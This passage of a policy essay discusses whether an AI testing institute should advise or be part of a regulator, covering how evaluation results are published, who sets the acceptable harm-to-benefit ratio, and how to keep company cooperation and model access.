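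Publication would turn part of the evaluators' advice into evidence that others can check, which would weaken the incentive to exaggerate. It would also bring in scientists who, unlike company employees, don't gain from faster AI development. But trade secrets limit what can be published, as Anthropic's removals in November showed, and someone would still have to decide how to act on the evidence. Cotra herself expects the industry will eventually need common standards and somebody to enforce them.

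### Who sets the price of an accident?

The ten-to-one ratio in the example is a judgement about how much harm people should risk for AI's benefits. An institute can estimate how likely an accident is, but expertise in testing AI doesn't give it a better claim than anyone else to choose that ratio. If the regulator raised the ratio to thirty to one, its best decision without advice would move from 0.76 to 0.85.

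A legislature could set the ratio, or at least minimum safeguards that reflect it, and leave the estimates to the institute. This division is imperfect because scientists make value judgements when they decide how much evidence to require, but they could reduce the problem by publishing results under several assumptions. Elected politicians are also biased and tend to neglect harms that would appear after they leave office. This is a reason to make their chosen ratio public and hard to change quietly.

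### Would companies stop cooperating?

The strongest practical argument for an advisory institute is that companies may share less with a body that can punish them. In the earlier example, losing the tests would harm the regulator nearly thirty times as much as choosing correctly between asking and delegating to the cautious institute could help it.

Yet voluntary access has never been complete or secure. In 2024, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that some developers hadn't let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, though Britain had not passed any new law to provoke the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say restoring access took 17 days.

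American law can interfere too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a 12 June order from the US commerce secretary telling Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company cut off every customer because it couldn't easily comply otherwise. Even if Britain had had the power to demand access, Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but the company might then choose not to sell it there, and Britain would still need an agreement with Washington.

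Separating the institute from the regulator may preserve some cooperation, but only if companies know what the institute will pass on. In American aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons with the aviation regulator. An AI institute could treat minor incidents the same way, but be required to tell the regulator about any model that seemed likely to cause severe harm. Companies would still have a reason to hide the worst findings, so the regulator would need its own power to demand them.
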